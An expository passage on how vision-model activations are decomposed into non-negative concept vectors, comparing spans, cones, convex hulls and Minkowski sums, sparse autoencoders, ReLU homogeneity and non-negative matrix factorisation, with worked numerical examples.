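# Non-negative and convex decompositions of vision model activations: cones, archetypes and Minkowski sums

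## Activations, concepts and four ways of combining vectors

A vision model, such as a program that labels photographs, turns an image into long vectors of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned, which is difficult partly because a single number in an activation seldom has a clear meaning. The same entry may rise for unrelated things such as cat faces and car bonnets. One family of methods therefore rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of reusable vectors, with no negative weights. Each of these vectors should match something a person could point to in a picture. Some of the methods also require the weights to add up to one, or sort the vectors into groups and take a separate mixture from each. Each rule confines the activations to a particular geometric shape, so choosing a rule amounts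 to a claim about how vision models store what they extract from an image.

### Activations in two kinds of vision model

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers, and each layer slides a bank of small filters over the output of the previous one. Every filter produces a grid of numbers, its feature map, with large values where the filter's pattern occurs. Most classic convolutional networks then apply a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, ends with 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells for an image of standard size. Reading these maps cell by cell gives 49 vectors of 2,048 numbers, each tied to a region of the image. Averaging each map over its 49 cells (average pooling) gives one vector of 2,048 numbers for the whole image, but discards information about location. Both kinds of vector count as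 activations. An average of non-negative numbers is non-negative, so average pooling after a ReLU never introduces a negative entry.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token, which later layers keep updating. The standard example in this literature is DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabeled images. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with 768 numbers per token and 261 tokens per image, 256 of which belong to patches. The other five (one "cls" token and four "registers") carry information about the image as a whole.

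Tokens exchange information through attention heads. For each token, a head assigns all the tokens non-negative weights that sum to one, then returns the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. A layer runs several heads in parallel, multiplies each output by a matrix and adds the results to the token's existing vector. A small feed-forward network then adds a further contribution. The running sum is called the residual stream, and "the activation of a vision transformer at layer 10" usually means the value of that sum after layer 10. Its entries can be negative.

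### What researchers mean by a concept

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that "concept" has no agreed definition, and that earlier work had only listed properties a concept should have, such as meaningfulness and coherence. They trace the working notion to the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues. To get a vector for "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, trains a linear classifier to distinguish the model's activations for the two sets, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept.

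This requires somebody to think of stripes beforehand. The methods described here work in the opposite order. An algorithm first finds a set of vectors that reconstruct the activations well, and people then look for what the images with the most weight on a given vector have in common. Some of the answers are surprisingly specific. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found a vector in DINOv2 that was active on barbers but not on their clients, and another for the shadows of dogs. In practice, a "concept" is whatever vector the algorithm outputs, and its name is a guess that further images can confirm or contradict.

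### One factorisation, many constraints

Stack $n$ activations of $p$ numbers each as the rows of a matrix $A$. For a convolutional network a row may stand for an image or a crop, for a transformer usually a token, so that a thousand images through the DINOv2 model above give 261,000 rows. The aim is to write

$$A \approx ZD,$$

where $D$, the dictionary, has $c$ rows $d_1, \dots, d_c$ of $p$ numbers each. Each row is an atom, that is, one concept vector. The matrix $Z$ has one row per activation and one column per atom. For a single activation $x$ with code $z = (z_1, \dots, z_c)$ the formula becomes

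$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_c d_c .$$

An algorithm searches for $Z$ and $D$ that make the squared error $\|A - ZD\|_F^2$ small. This error is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of $A$ and $ZD$.

A small error is not enough to identify the right atoms. For any invertible $c \times c$ matrix $M$, $ZD = (ZM)(M^{-1}D)$, so the atoms in $M^{-1}D$ rebuild the data exactly as well as those in $D$, even though they may look entirely different. The choice between them has to come from the constraints on $Z$ and $D$. Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that the main concept-extraction methods for vision up to then (ACE, ICE and CRAFT), together with the sparse autoencoders described below, all minimise this error but differ in the constraints they place on the two matrices.

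They also don't use the arrangement of the rows, because the error is a sum over rows and the usual constraints on $Z$ apply to each row separately. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove for sparse autoencoders that shuffling an image's tokens and their codes in the same way leaves the objective unchanged. The objective therefore treats two adjacent patches of the same rabbit as unrelated samples, although the same team found that a DINOv2 token's true neighbours predict it better than the same number of random tokens from the same image.

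### Span, cone, hull and Minkowski sum

Once the atoms are fixed, the rule for the weights determines which vectors a sum of atoms can reach. Three such rules give three standard sets:

$$\operatorname{span}(d_1,\dots,d_c) = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_j z_j d_j : z_j \text{ any real number}\Big\}$$

$$\operatorname{cone}(d_1,\dots,d_c) = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_j z_j d_j : z_j \ge 0\Big\}$$

$$\operatorname{conv}(d_1,\dots,d_c) = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_j z_j d_j : z_j \ge 0,\ \textstyle\sum_j z_j = 1\Big\}$$

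The names are linear span, cone (or conic hull) and convex hull. The convex hull of finitely many points is also called a polytope; triangles and cubes are examples. Each rule tightens the one before, so the hull lies inside the cone and the cone inside the span. The Minkowski sum combines whole sets instead of single vectors. For two sets $P$ and $Q$ it contains every result of adding a point of one to a point of the other:

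$$P \oplus Q = \{\,p + q : p \in P,\ q \in Q\,\}.$$

Two vectors in the plane are enough to see all four. Let $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (1,1)$. They are not parallel, so every point $(x,y)$ has exactly one pair of weights, namely

$$(x,y) = (x-y)\,a + y\,b .$$

The span is therefore the whole plane. In the cone, both weights must be at least zero, so $0 \le y \le x$. This gives an unbounded 45-degree wedge between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. In the convex hull, the weights must also add up to one. Since $(x-y)+y = x$, this forces $x = 1$ and leaves the vertical segment from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

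For the Minkowski sum take the segments $[0,a]$ and $[0,b]$, which run from the origin to each vector. A point of $[0,a]$ is $sa$ with $s$ between 0 and 1, a point of $[0,b]$ is $tb$ with $t$ in the same range, and the two numbers vary independently. The sums $sa + tb$ fill a parallelogram with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Four test points separate the sets:

| Point | Weight on $a$ | Weight on $b$ | In the span | In the cone | In the parallelogram | In the hull |
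|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (5, 2) | 3 | 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | yes | no | no | no |

Suppose $a$ stands for fur and $b$ for grass. The point $(0,1)$ is grass minus fur, and only the span contains it. Negative coefficients make reconstruction easy but are hard to interpret, because an atom may enter a sum only to cancel part of another. A cone allows no negative coefficients, so nothing cancels. Each atom is either absent or present at any strength, and doubling an activation leaves it in the cone. A convex hull also fixes the total of the coefficients, so only their proportions can vary. More fur then means less grass, and doubling a point in this example's hull moves it outside the hull.

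The Minkowski sum lies in between: weights must sum to one within each group, but each group's weights are set independently. The segment $[0,a]$ is the hull of two points (no fur, full fur), and a position along it does not constrain the position along $[0,b]$. In the DINOv2 study, Fel and colleagues give the example of a token that is a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures, represented by adding the three mixtures together. This is the idea behind their Minkowski representation hypothesis. The parallelogram is also the convex hull of its four corners, so the shape of a data cloud is not enough to tell whether one mixture or a sum of two produced it.

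The established methods fit into this scheme as follows.

| Method | Rule for the codes $Z$ | Rule for the atoms $D$ | Where $ZD$ can lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | one entry per row is 1, the rest are 0 | none | on the atoms themselves |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | none | perpendicular, length 1 | linear span |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative entry | no negative entry | cone |
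| Archetypal analysis | no negative entry, rows add up to 1 | each atom a mixture of real activations | convex hull |
| Sparse autoencoder | few non-zero entries, usually none negative | usually length 1 | cone, few atoms at a time |

(PCA normally subtracts the average activation first, which shifts the span away from the origin.)

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most current work on concept extraction starts from the linear representation hypothesis, or LRH. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, complain that people have attached the name to several different observations, and distil a definition from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. An activation $x$ with $p$ entries satisfies the LRH if $x = zD$ for some dictionary of $c$ atoms and some code $z$, under three conditions:

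1. Overcompleteness: there are far more atoms than dimensions, $c \gg p$.
2. Near-orthogonality: every atom has length 1, and for any two different atoms $|d_i \cdot d_j| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small.
3. Sparsity: at most $k$ entries of $z$ are non-zero, with $k \ll c$.

The conditions depend on one another. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions. If small overlaps are acceptable, however, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, a fact that Costa and colleagues take from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The price is interference. To read off how much of atom $j$ an activation contains, take the dot product:

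$$x \cdot d_j = z_j + \sum_{i \ne j} z_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The sum on the right is noise from the other active atoms. Suppose eight atoms are active with weight 1 each and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The reading is at least $1 - 7 \times 0.05 = 0.65$ for an active atom and at most $8 \times 0.05 = 0.4$ for an inactive one, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. With a hundred active atoms, the same bound no longer guarantees separation, so the hypothesis needs sparsity as well as a large dictionary.

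Papers still define the LRH differently. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) uses "LRH" only for the claim that activations are linear combinations of vectors, and treats the claim that there are more features than dimensions as a separate "superposition hypothesis". The vision papers usually use the three-condition version. Those conditions don't mention people, and Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that they may be necessary for human-readable concepts but are not sufficient. In their experiments on vision models, the standard measures of dictionary quality did not agree with one another or with a score of how well a written description of an atom predicts where the atom is active.

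### Sparse autoencoders, and why "linear" often means "conic"

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to find such a dictionary. Its encoder computes a code from an activation, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \sigma\big((x - b_{\text{pre}})W + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = zD + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $W$, $D$ and the offsets $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, with a penalty or a hard limit on the number of active atoms. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. An SAE instead runs the encoder once, which is much faster but, as Mencattini and colleagues note, may not find the best code. For the DINOv2 model above, Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 atoms for 768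 dimensions, allowed eight active atoms per token, and recovered more than 88 per cent of the variance in the activations.

The LRH as defined above leaves the sign of the weights open. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, emphasise this because the sign can carry the meaning of a two-way concept. For example, one direction may lead towards "king" and its reverse towards "queen". But the three usual choices of $\sigma$ never output a negative code. A ReLU zeroes negative entries, a JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets any negative ones among them to zero. *Archetypal SAE* reports non-negative codes for every SAE it compares, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, state explicitly that the reconstructions lie in a cone. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*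 (2026) includes non-negative coefficients in its statement of the hypothesis. Papers in this literature that call a representation "linear" have therefore often assumed that it is conic.

Strictly speaking, the reachable set is a union of many thin cones, one for each choice of $k$ atoms, and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ moves their common tip away from the origin.

The sign rule does not always exclude much, because a dictionary can contain both an atom and its opposite. In the plane example, the cone of $a$, $-a$, $b$ and $-b$ is the whole plane again. With enough atoms, non-negativity may restrict nothing on its own, leaving the limit on how many atoms are active at once as the only constraint. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that every two-way concept then takes up two dictionary atoms that are never active together. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the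 $k$ entries of largest magnitude, whatever their sign. They report better reconstruction and more readable atoms than with TopK and JumpReLU, but they tested only language models, not vision models.

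## Why ReLU activations suggest cones rather than subspaces

The rule against negative weights is most clearly justified when activations cannot be negative, as in the ReLU layers of a convolutional network. The argument for describing activations with cones starts with these layers.

### The argument

Straight after a ReLU, every entry of an activation is zero or more. An activation with $p$ entries therefore lies in the non-negative orthant, which is a quarter of the plane for $p = 2$ and an eighth of ordinary space for $p = 3$. The orthant is a cone because adding non-negative vectors, or scaling them by a positive number, never produces a negative entry. It contains no whole line, because at least one entry changes at a steady rate along any line and so becomes negative in one direction. Every linear subspace except the origin contains a whole line, so the origin is the only subspace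 that fits inside the orthant.

Average pooling keeps activations in the non-negative orthant. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) assume non-negative activations, note that any architecture with ReLUs satisfies this assumption, and pool the activations before factorising them. However, whether the assumption holds depends on the layer, because even in a network with ReLUs, the output of a convolution just before its ReLU has both signs. The residual stream of a vision transformer also has both signs.

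A second consideration is how activations respond to contrast. A function $f$ is positively homogeneous if

$$f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x) \quad \text{for every } \lambda \ge 0.$$

The ReLU has this property, since $\max(0, \lambda t) = \lambda \max(0, t)$. Multiplication by a weight matrix has it too, and a convolution is a multiplication of that sort. In a network of two such layers the factor $\lambda$ passes straight through:

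$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 \lambda x)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\lambda W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)\big) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)\big).$$

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove the general result for networks of any depth, including those with average pooling, max pooling and skip connections. The result requires that no layer has a bias, the constant that a layer normally adds after multiplying by its weights. If pixel values are centred on zero, halving them all halves the contrast of the picture. In a bias-free network, the activation then also halves and keeps its direction. The activations for copies of one image at different contrasts therefore lie on a single ray from the origin. The ray's direction can naturally be read as what the picture contains, and the distance along it as how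 strongly that content appears.

Suppose an atom stands for wheels. A weight of 2 might mean two wheels, or one large and clear wheel, and a weight of 0 means no wheel, but a weight of -2 has no clear meaning. If weights are amounts of things present, they should add up and never cancel. The *CRAFT* paper gives this absence of cancellation as a reason why its decompositions are easy to interpret.

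The factorization $A \approx ZD$ should therefore have no negative entries in $Z$, with the concepts as the edges of a cone. An edge (or extremal ray) is a ray that no non-negative combination of the cone's other rays can produce.

### What PCA does to non-negative data

PCA does not constrain signs, so its reconstructions can leave the non-negative orthant. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for wheels and one for leaves, and take four image crops: a wheel, a leaf and two patches of empty sky.

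$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average row is $(1,1)$. Subtracting it leaves $(3,-1)$, $(-1,3)$ and two copies of $(-1,-1)$. The direction along which these vary most is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, "wheel minus leaf", which accounts for 16 of the 24 units of squared variation. Keeping only this component and adding the average back gives

$$\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

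A ReLU layer could not output either of the first two rows. The reconstruction has a negative amount of leaf in the wheel crop, and some wheel and some leaf in an empty sky. PCA stored two vectors here, the average and the component, but two non-negative atoms, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, would have rebuilt the matrix exactly.

A low-rank approximation of a non-negative matrix can have negative entries even if the average isn't subtracted first. For example, the best rank-two approximation of the matrix with rows $(2,1,0)$, $(1,2,1)$ and $(0,1,2)$ turns both zeros into about $-0.15$. These entries could be clipped to zero, but the clipped matrix is in general no longer a sum of two components.

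On real networks the effect is moderate. In their 2023 comparison of extraction methods, Fel and colleagues factorised the penultimate-layer activations of three convolutional networks, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. On ResNet-50, PCA had a relative error of 0.54 and NMF 0.57. This is expected, since no factorisation of the same rank can have a smaller squared error than PCA on the data it fits. But PCA's reconstructions lay further from the nearest real activation (0.36 against 0.29 for NMF). On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, that difference almost vanished (0.16 against 0.15). The distance also includes every kind of departure from the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of negative entries.

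### Biases

Nearly all trained vision networks have biases, and a bias is enough to break homogeneity. Suppose a layer receives a single number $t$ and outputs $(\max(0,t), \max(0, t - 0.5))$. At $t = 1$ the output is $(1, 0.5)$. Halving the input to $t = 0.5$ gives $(0.5, 0)$, which points in a different direction because the second neuron has switched off.

In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in practice. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without biases, then multiplied the test images by smaller and smaller numbers. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

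| Multiplier | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With biases | 75.37 | 66.72 | 47.27 | 3.39 | 0.10 |
| Without biases | 73.82 | 73.82 | 73.82 | 73.82 | 73.82 |

The bottom row is constant, as the theorem guarantees. To get this result, the team also had to replace batch normalisation, a standard component that subtracts an average and adds a learned offset, and so acts as a bias.

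Training without biases lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only about 1.5 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues likewise found that top-5 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of images whose true label is among the five best guesses) fell only from 79.21 to 78.54 per cent for AlexNet and from 92.56 to 91.12 per cent for a version of ResNet-50. Both teams removed the biases before training, so their results don't show that biases do little in ordinary networks. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) instead set the biases to zero in ImageNet classifiers that were already trained, which are the networks people want to interpret. Most of the modern ones stopped working, and every affected network used batch normalisation.

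Bias-free ReLU networks also have a theoretical limitation, because they always give images on the same ray the same label. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) points out that such networks therefore cannot approximate arbitrary functions, however large they are. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) gives two reasons why this seldom matters. Researchers normalise their datasets, so two different images hardly ever lie on the same ray. Some datasets also have pixels that never change, such as the top-left corner of every handwritten digit in MNIST, and these pixels act as a bias.

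Part of this geometry still holds when the network has biases. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) splits the output of a ReLU network into a homogeneous part and a remainder due to the biases, and shows that the remainder is constant while the input stays in one linear region, where the same neurons are on. The same algebra applies to a hidden layer. Within such a region $f(x) = Jx + c$ for some matrix $J$ and offset $c$, so $f(\lambda x) = \lambda Jx + c$. Changing the contrast still moves the activation along a straight line, but the line starts from $c$ instead of the origin. A decomposition with a learned offset, such as the $b_{\text{pre}}$ of a sparse autoencoder, therefore fits these activations better than a cone with its tip at zero, although one offset cannot match every region because $c$ changes between regions.

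Even perfect homogeneity would not guarantee that the activations form a cone in the sense used here, because it makes the set closed under scaling but not necessarily under addition. For example, a bias-free layer that maps a number $t$ to $(\max(0,t), \max(0,-t))$ outputs only points on the two non-negative half-axes. It can produce $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but not their sum $(1,1)$. Homogeneity supports treating directions as the units of description, but only data can support the separate assumption that the directions of two concepts add when both concepts are in the picture.

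### The orthant already has edges

A ReLU's output is non-negative whatever bias the layer adds before it. But non-negativity alone is too weak a constraint to guarantee an informative decomposition. *The Nondecreasing Rank* (2025) states that the edges of the non-negative orthant are exactly the coordinate axes. In a neural network, each of these axes corresponds to a single neuron. Any non-negative $A$ therefore has an exact conic decomposition that requires no computation, namely $Z = A$ and $D = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and each atom is one neuron. This decomposition satisfies the sign constraint but explains nothing, because single neurons seldom have a clear meaning.

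A cone description is therefore useful only if activations fill just a thin part of the orthant and a cone with far fewer edges than there are neurons encloses that part, at least approximately. The ReLU guarantees only that activations are non-negative. Whether they also fit in such a cone depends on what the network has learned and on which images go into $A$.

### A cone can need more atoms than a subspace

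The sign rule also has a price in atoms. Suppose four neurons respond to red, round, square and blue, in that order, and show the network a red disc, a red box, a blue disc and a blue box:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of atoms that rebuild it exactly with weights of any sign. Here it is 3, because the last row is the second plus the third minus the first (a blue box is a red box plus a blue disc minus a red disc). The non-negative rank is the smallest number when neither atoms nor weights may be negative, and for this matrix it is 4.

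The matrix needs four atoms because it has four ones that each require a different atom: "red" in the first row, "square" in the second, "round" in the third and "blue" in the fourth. If the same atom contributed to "red" in the first row and "square" in the second, it would have positive entries for both red and square, and the first row would use it. The red disc would then come out partly square, since no negative numbers are available to cancel the error. The other five pairs fail in the same way.

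The same fact can be shown geometrically. All four rows lie in the three-dimensional subspace where red plus blue equals round plus square. Within this subspace, the non-negative points whose entries sum to 2 form a square with the four rows as its corners. A cone with three edges would have a triangular slice at that level, and any triangle containing all four corners must extend outside the square, where at least one entry is negative.

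A non-negative matrix of rank 1 or 2 has a non-negative rank equal to its ordinary rank. In the rank 2 case, all the rows lie in a flat wedge, so each row is a non-negative combination of the wedge's two edges. From rank 3 upwards, the non-negative rank can be larger than the ordinary rank, and computing it is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

With four atoms allowed, the example has at least two exact non-negative solutions. One takes the four neurons as atoms and describes each object by its colour and its shape. The other takes the four rows as atoms, so that "red disc" becomes a single concept. The first may seem preferable because attributes seem more basic than combinations, but the cone constraint doesn't favour either solution. The square slice is also a Minkowski sum of two segments, one from red to blue and one from round to square, which describes the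 objects more compactly than either cone.

### Absence as evidence

The wheel argument assumed that a concept's strength measures something in the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study neurons for which this is false. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept, for a given image, if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs only a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and a positive input from elsewhere, so that it has an activation to lower. For example, if $s$ is the strength of an Irish setter's coat and $u$ is the strength of a spaniel's snout, the neuron $\max(0, s - u)$ responds to "setter coat and no spaniel snout". It outputs 3 when $s = 3$ and $u = 0$, but only 1 if $u$ rises to 2.

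The team also built a tiny network by hand, modelled on a motion detector in the fruit fly, with one output equal to rightward motion minus leftward motion. Two standard explanation methods failed to reveal that leftward motion mattered at all. One highlights the influential pixels, and the other collects the inputs that activate the detector most, which contain no leftward motion.

A neuron that encodes the absence of a feature still outputs zero or more, so the activations stay in the orthant and a non-negative factorisation still runs, but the result is harder to interpret. An atom for setters might be strong partly because spaniel features are missing, and a gallery of the image crops with the most weight on that atom would not show those features.

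The next layer's weights can also reintroduce negative numbers, so concepts with non-negative codes, which never cancel within the activation, can still count against each other in the decision. A final classification layer computes a score $w \cdot x$ (plus a bias) for each class, and with $x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$ the score splits into terms $z_j (w \cdot d_j)$. If the spaniel-snout atom has coefficient $z_j = 2$ in an image, and $w \cdot d_j = -1.5$ for "Irish setter", that atom lowers the setter score by 3.

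"Minus two wheels" may even be meaningful before the ReLU, where it could describe a neuron whose value is far below zero. The ReLU then maps $-0.1$ and $-10$ to the same zero. Hesse and colleagues criticise earlier work for labelling neurons from post-ReLU activations, in which a strongly inhibited neuron looks the same as an idle one. They propose looking for the inputs that minimise the pre-ReLU value, which cannot be recovered by factorising post-ReLU activations.

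### The "cone effect" is a different cone

Papers on models that handle both images and text use "cone" in a different sense, to describe final activation vectors, or embeddings, that crowd into a narrow range of angles. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this cone effect in a ResNet-18 and in the image and text halves of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. For each of these three networks, it computed the embeddings of 5,000 images or captions and compared all pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Unrelated vectors in hundreds of dimensions should have similarities near 0, but the averages were 0.56 for the ResNet, 0.47 for CLIP's image half and 0.51 for its text half, and no pair in any network fell below 0.01.

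The crowding comes from the nonlinear layers rather than from training. The average similarity was 0.99 in a ResNet with random weights, and random noise as input also produced the crowding, but random networks without nonlinear layers showed little of it. If two perpendicular vectors pass through a wide random layer without biases and then a ReLU, the cosine between them rises from 0 to about $1/\pi \approx 0.32$. A second such layer raises it to about 0.49. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that each random ReLU layer very probably reduces the angle between two vectors unless it is already small.

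Non-negative vectors can't have a negative cosine, so positivity alone could explain the effect. But the team state that none of the three networks ends in a ReLU, which rules out that explanation for the two halves of CLIP. The ResNet is less clear, because the standard ResNet-18 applies a ReLU after its last addition, just before pooling, and positivity would then be enough to prevent negative cosines.

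Later papers also use "cone" in the angular sense. Restrepo et al. (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*, describe embeddings concentrated within narrow angular regions, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) places image and text embeddings in two "hypercones", each around its own central direction. Such a cone is the set of vectors within a fixed angle of a centre $m$. It is round, so in three or more dimensions it has infinitely many edges and no finite set of atoms generates it.

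Neither kind of cone implies the other. The vectors $(10,-1,0)$ and $(10,0,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.99 and would count as a narrow cone, but each has a negative entry. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are non-negative but 90 degrees apart, the largest angle possible between non-negative vectors. Subtracting the average also affects the two kinds differently. Centring a tight bundle of vectors spreads their directions out, while centring non-negative data, as in the PCA example, creates negative entries that NMF cannot accept. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) links the cone effect to a large difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. A high average cosine is thus no evidence for a cone with concepts as its edges.

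### Attempts to test for conic structure

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, come closest to measuring the cone itself. They compare the cone of a sparse autoencoder's atoms with the directions of a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores an image on human-named concepts and then predicts the label from those scores. For each human-named direction, they look for the best sparse, non-negative combination of atoms. They define coverage as the share of the direction's squared length that this combination recovers.

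On ImageNet activations from ResNet-50, a trained autoencoder had a coverage of 0.17, while an untrained one with random atoms had 0.87. For DINOv2, the trained autoencoder had 0.01 and the untrained one 0.87. The trained autoencoders did much better on other measures, such as how well their codes predict the human concept scores (an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.27 for DINOv2), so they had clearly learned something, and the coverage of their cones was a poor guide to it. Rocchi and colleagues attribute the high coverage of random atoms to their lack of structure, and elementary geometry supports this. Their dictionaries normally had twice as many atoms as dimensions, and when that many directions are drawn at random, symmetrically about the origin, there is an even chance that their cone fills the entire space.

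Trained atoms may score low for a more ordinary reason than missing concepts. The bottleneck model computes scores by multiplying activations by its directions, as a classification layer does, so these directions can have negative components that lower a concept's score. We therefore have no strong reason to expect them to lie in a cone of building blocks.

These results compare one fitted cone with another set of directions, so they don't show whether the activations are themselves conic in any sense beyond being non-negative. No study appears to have tested that directly on vision models. Fitting signed and non-negative dictionaries of equal size and scoring both on new images would show how much the non-negativity constraint worsens the fit. Refitting the non-negative dictionary after shuffling each neuron's values across images would show how much of its success comes from non-negativity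 alone, because shuffling keeps every entry non-negative but destroys the relations between neurons. The 2023 errors for PCA and NMF are a rough version of the first comparison, and they suggest that the constraint worsens the fit only slightly on ResNet-50, though both errors are large.

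## How non-negative matrix factorisation finds a cone

Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, is the standard way to fit a cone to non-negative data. According to Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Paatero and Tapper introduced it in 1994, and it became popular after a 1999 article by Lee and Seung. The user supplies an activation matrix $A$, chooses a number of atoms $c$, and runs an algorithm that tries to solve

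$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0} \|A - ZD\|_F^2 .$$

With the dictionary $D$ fixed, each row of $Z$ affects the error of only one activation, and the best row gives the point of $\operatorname{cone}(d_1,\dots,d_c)$ nearest to that activation. Fitting NMF therefore means looking for $c$ rays in the non-negative orthant whose cone minimises the sum of squared distances to the activations. Donoho and Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* describes the case of an exact fit, in which the cone contains all the data and the orthant contains the cone.

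The data can determine at most the ray each atom lies on, not the atom's length. Doubling an atom and halving all its weights leaves $ZD$ unchanged, so a weight of 2 means nothing until the atom's length is fixed. One atom's weights can safely be compared across images, but comparing the weights of different atoms requires a convention, such as giving every atom length 1.

### The multiplicative updates

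The squared error is convex in $Z$ for fixed $D$, and in $D$ for fixed $Z$, but not in both together. Most algorithms therefore alternate between the two matrices. The best-known rules come from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*:

$$Z \leftarrow Z \circ \frac{A D^\top}{Z D D^\top}, \qquad D \leftarrow D \circ \frac{Z^\top A}{Z^\top Z D},$$

where $\circ$ and the fraction bar multiply and divide entry by entry.

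These rules are gradient descent with an unusual step size. The gradient of $\tfrac12\|A - ZD\|_F^2$ with respect to $Z$ is $ZDD^\top - AD^\top$. An ordinary gradient step subtracts a small multiple of this and can push an entry below zero. If the entry $Z_{ij}$ instead gets its own step size, $Z_{ij}/(ZDD^\top)_{ij}$, the step becomes

$$Z_{ij} - \frac{Z_{ij}}{(ZDD^\top)_{ij}}\Big[(ZDD^\top)_{ij} - (AD^\top)_{ij}\Big] = Z_{ij}\,\frac{(AD^\top)_{ij}}{(ZDD^\top)_{ij}} .$$

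Each update multiplies a non-negative number by a ratio of non-negative numbers, so the result can't be negative. Large gradient steps can overshoot, and these steps are not small, but Lee and Seung prove that these updates never increase the error. For each row, they construct a simpler quadratic function that equals the error at the current point and lies on or above it everywhere else. The update moves to the minimum of that quadratic, where the true error can be no larger than before.

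Here is one round on three activations with two neurons each, starting from two arbitrary atoms and equal weights:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row of $ZD$ is $(2,2)$, and the squared error is 4. For the update of $Z$,

$$AD^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 5 \\ 5 & 7 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad ZDD^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 8 \\ 8 & 8 \\ 8 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.4375 & 0.3125 \\ 0.3125 & 0.4375 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

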